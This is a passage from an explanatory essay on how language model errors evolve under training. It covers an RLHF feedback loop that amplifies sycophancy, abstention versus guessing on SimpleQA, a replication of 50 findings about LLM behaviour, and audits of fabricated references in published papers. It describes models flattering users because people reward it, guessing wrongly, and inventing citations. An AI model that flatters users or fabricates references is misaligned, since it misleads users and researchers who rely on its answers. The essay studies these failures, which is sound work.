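Users may give a thumbs-up to an answer that makes them feel vindicated. If the developer trains on that rating, the next model becomes somewhat more likely to side with its users, who then supply the next set of ratings. The harm, perhaps an unrepaired friendship, comes later and is not recorded in the data. Cheng and colleagues call this a perverse incentive, because "the very feature that causes harm also drives engagement."

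A mild preference for flattery can have a large effect if training is repeated. If people choose a flattering answer over a candid one in 60% of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model gives flattery a reward about 0.41 higher. At β = 0.5, each round of training multiplies the odds of flattery by 2.25. If every round starts from the previous round's model, a model that initially flatters 10% of the time does so 20% of the time after one round, 36% after two and 56% after three. The KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because its reference model also changes each round.

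Cheng and colleagues did not test this loop, because they compared people's reactions to models but did not train new models on those reactions. They also tested released models, so their results can't show which stage of training made the models sycophantic. The GPT-4o update is the closest documented case of users' reactions influencing a product, and OpenAI interrupted that process within days.

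Developers can also reduce harmful behavior. In the chat interface, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found less sycophancy, escalation and reinforcement of delusions in ChatGPT-5 than in ChatGPT-4o, and it attributes such differences to companies' policy choices. But the updated models still showed substantial levels of harmful behavior. The audit also found that two conversations with nearly the same average level of a behavior could develop very differently turn by turn. An average can therefore hide the difference between a conversation that becomes steadily more delusional and one that starts badly and recovers, though the first is presumably more worrying.

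### Fewer guesses in GPT-5

Sycophancy grew in one product update and seems to have fallen in a later product. OpenAI's figures also show a large change in what models do when they don't know an answer. The figures come from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions on which responses are graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI published them in the GPT-5 system card, a document reporting the model's tests, and Kalai and colleagues use them to illustrate their argument about guessing. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the last two are calculated from them.

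| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Share of attempted answers that were right | 46% | 24% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all failures to give the right answer | 33% | 99% |

o4-mini would rank slightly above GPT-5-thinking-mini on a leaderboard that counts only right answers, although it gave almost three times as many wrong ones. The two models fail to give the right answer about equally often, but in those cases o4-mini nearly always guesses, whereas GPT-5-thinking-mini usually abstains.

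The totals also imply that on at least 27 of every 100 questions, GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained where o4-mini had answered wrongly. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52 of every 100, and o4-mini could have answered at most 24 of those correctly and abstained on at most one.

GPT-5-thinking-mini also seems to have abstained on the right questions. It attempted 48% of the questions and got 22% of all questions right. If o4-mini had attempted a random 48%, it would have got about 12% of all questions right. Unless GPT-5-thinking-mini could answer many more questions correctly than o4-mini, it must have abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong.

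The difference looks like the effect of rewarding abstention, but OpenAI's figures can't establish that because they compare two products, not copies of one model that differ in a single reward. In the experiments that did reward abstention, models lost between 0.15 and 0.66 right answers for each wrong answer they avoided. Here the newer model lost 2 right answers while avoiding 49 wrong ones, or about 0.04 for each wrong answer avoided. Such a low ratio suggests that the newer model may also have learned more facts, or been better at identifying which questions it could answer correctly.

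Reasoning before answering may also lead models to abstain more, but it isn't enough on its own. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reported that o1-mini and o1-preview, which spend longer thinking, left more questions unattempted than GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, and suggested that reasoning may help a model identify questions it can't answer correctly. But o4-mini, which also reasons before answering, abstained on only 1% of questions.

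Error rates in system cards can also differ greatly from those in everyday use. In the later GPT-5.4 Thinking card, OpenAI warns that the error rates on its hardest safety tests don't represent average use, because it built the tests around cases that existing models handled badly. Those tests check for prohibited content rather than factual mistakes, but the same problem can arise with any kind of error. A test made from an old model's failures is likely to make a new model look more reliable than the old one, even if the new model fails just as often overall but on different prompts.

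### Which known weaknesses faded

Comparing two models reveals little about the longer trend. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited claims about language models' behavior. They ran the tests on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026, then estimated how much of each original effect remained by the end of that period.

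A relative effect of 1 means a weakness is as strong as in the original paper, and 0 means it is gone. Queen and Zou call a claim expired if a fifth or less of the effect remains. For example, in a 2023 study, 55% of the references ChatGPT gave were fake. If the effect is that percentage, the claim expires when the trend falls to 11%. An expired weakness can therefore still occur, and it can remain strong in individual models.

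| Verdict | Claims | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | Miscounting letters, fabricating references, missing facts in the middle of long texts, abandoning correct answers when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 | Inventing the names of software packages, hallucinating in niche subjects, social biases, preferring longer answers when judging |
| Persisted | 8 | Mostly preferences and judgment |
| Strengthened | 3 | Praise that follows the user's preference, judges' preference for their own output, uneven choices when asked for random numbers |

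Published claims about model behavior that later stopped being true did so after about 16 months on average, according to UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references*, but the time varied widely. A tendency to overcomplicate simple math problems faded about a month and a half after researchers described it, while a tendency to describe Black women as resilient disproportionately often lasted more than three years.

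Praise that matches what the user already likes grew, but this does not show that models are becoming more sycophantic in general. Six of the eleven claims about sycophancy and deception expired, including the finding that models abandon correct answers under challenge. A plausible reason for the difference is that developers can use an answer key to detect when a model abandons a correct answer, which makes this error easy to penalize. They have no answer key for undeserved praise, and Cheng and colleagues found that people reward it. Queen and Zou did not test this explanation.

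The pattern suggests that the remaining failures are harder to check than those that have faded. But the 50 claims are not a representative sample of errors. Researchers tend to cite striking failures, which can shrink a lot, and once a failure is well known, developers can train against it or include the published test in their training data. The claims also cover only old weaknesses, so they miss any new ones. And because the study compares each effect with its original size, it doesn't show what share of a current model's errors belongs to each type.

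The trend also cannot be attributed to RLHF, because the 20 models differ in size, pretraining, reasoning and post-training, and Queen and Zou repeated the original tests without varying how the models were trained. They published the results online without peer review. Turner (2026) defends that choice in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, arguing that months of review might have made the results outdated. As an example of the usual delay, he describes a 2026 paper that drew conclusions about generative AI from tests of GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

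Outdated models are a smaller problem for training experiments than for surveys of models' weaknesses. If two copies of an old model were trained with different rewards but are otherwise identical, the difference in their behavior still shows how the reward affected that model, though it may not show how large the effect would be in current models.

### Fabricated references in published papers

References are useful for studying errors in deployed models because a cited paper either exists or doesn't. When Queen and Zou repeated a 2023 test, recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented references, though some other models still invented them. Fake references have nonetheless become more common in published research.

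The Polish report *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (Spider's Web, 2026), whose title begins "They cite studies that don't exist", describes an audit of 500,000 papers in physics, chemistry, materials science, engineering and computer science, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University. A program compared the cited titles of 21.6 million references that had a DOI, a permanent digital identifier, with publication databases. It flagged 1,135 references in 619 papers. Two experts reviewed a random sample of 400 and confirmed that 85.8% were fictitious.

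The number of papers containing a suspicious reference rose from 6.3 per 10,000 in 2023 to 15.4 in 2025 and 23 in the first quarter of 2026. Twenty-seven papers, each with at least five such references, accounted for more than a third of all flagged references.

The rise is consistent with the improvement in new models. If a model fabricates references a tenth as often as its predecessor but researchers use it for 40 times as many references, the number of fabrications still quadruples. Researchers also continue to use older models, and a paper may appear long after its authors wrote it. Topaz thinks wider use of language models, including older ones, probably explains the increase. His audit can't show that a model produced every fictitious reference, because authors also make mistakes.

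A larger audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026), strengthens the case that language models are involved. It examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four research archives and conservatively estimated that 146,932 hallucinated references appeared in 2025. They were especially common in fields that adopted AI quickly and in manuscripts whose wording showed signs of AI assistance. Yin's estimate is far higher than the Columbia count, perhaps partly because the Columbia team's program would not have checked made-up references that had no DOI.

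These counts can't be used to estimate what share of a model's invented references are convincing. Authors delete the fake references they notice, and archive moderators and journals catch some of the rest. The audits count only the fakes that got past these checks, so they overrepresent errors that people are likely to miss. Even so, Yin found that moderation and publication removed only a fraction of the fakes.

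Hallucinated references disproportionately credit men and scholars who are already prominent. A familiar name makes a fake reference more believable to a reader who knows the field but doesn't look up the paper. The audits provide no evidence linking this pattern to RLHF. Pretraining alone could produce it, since prominent researchers' names appear more often in the text models learn from.
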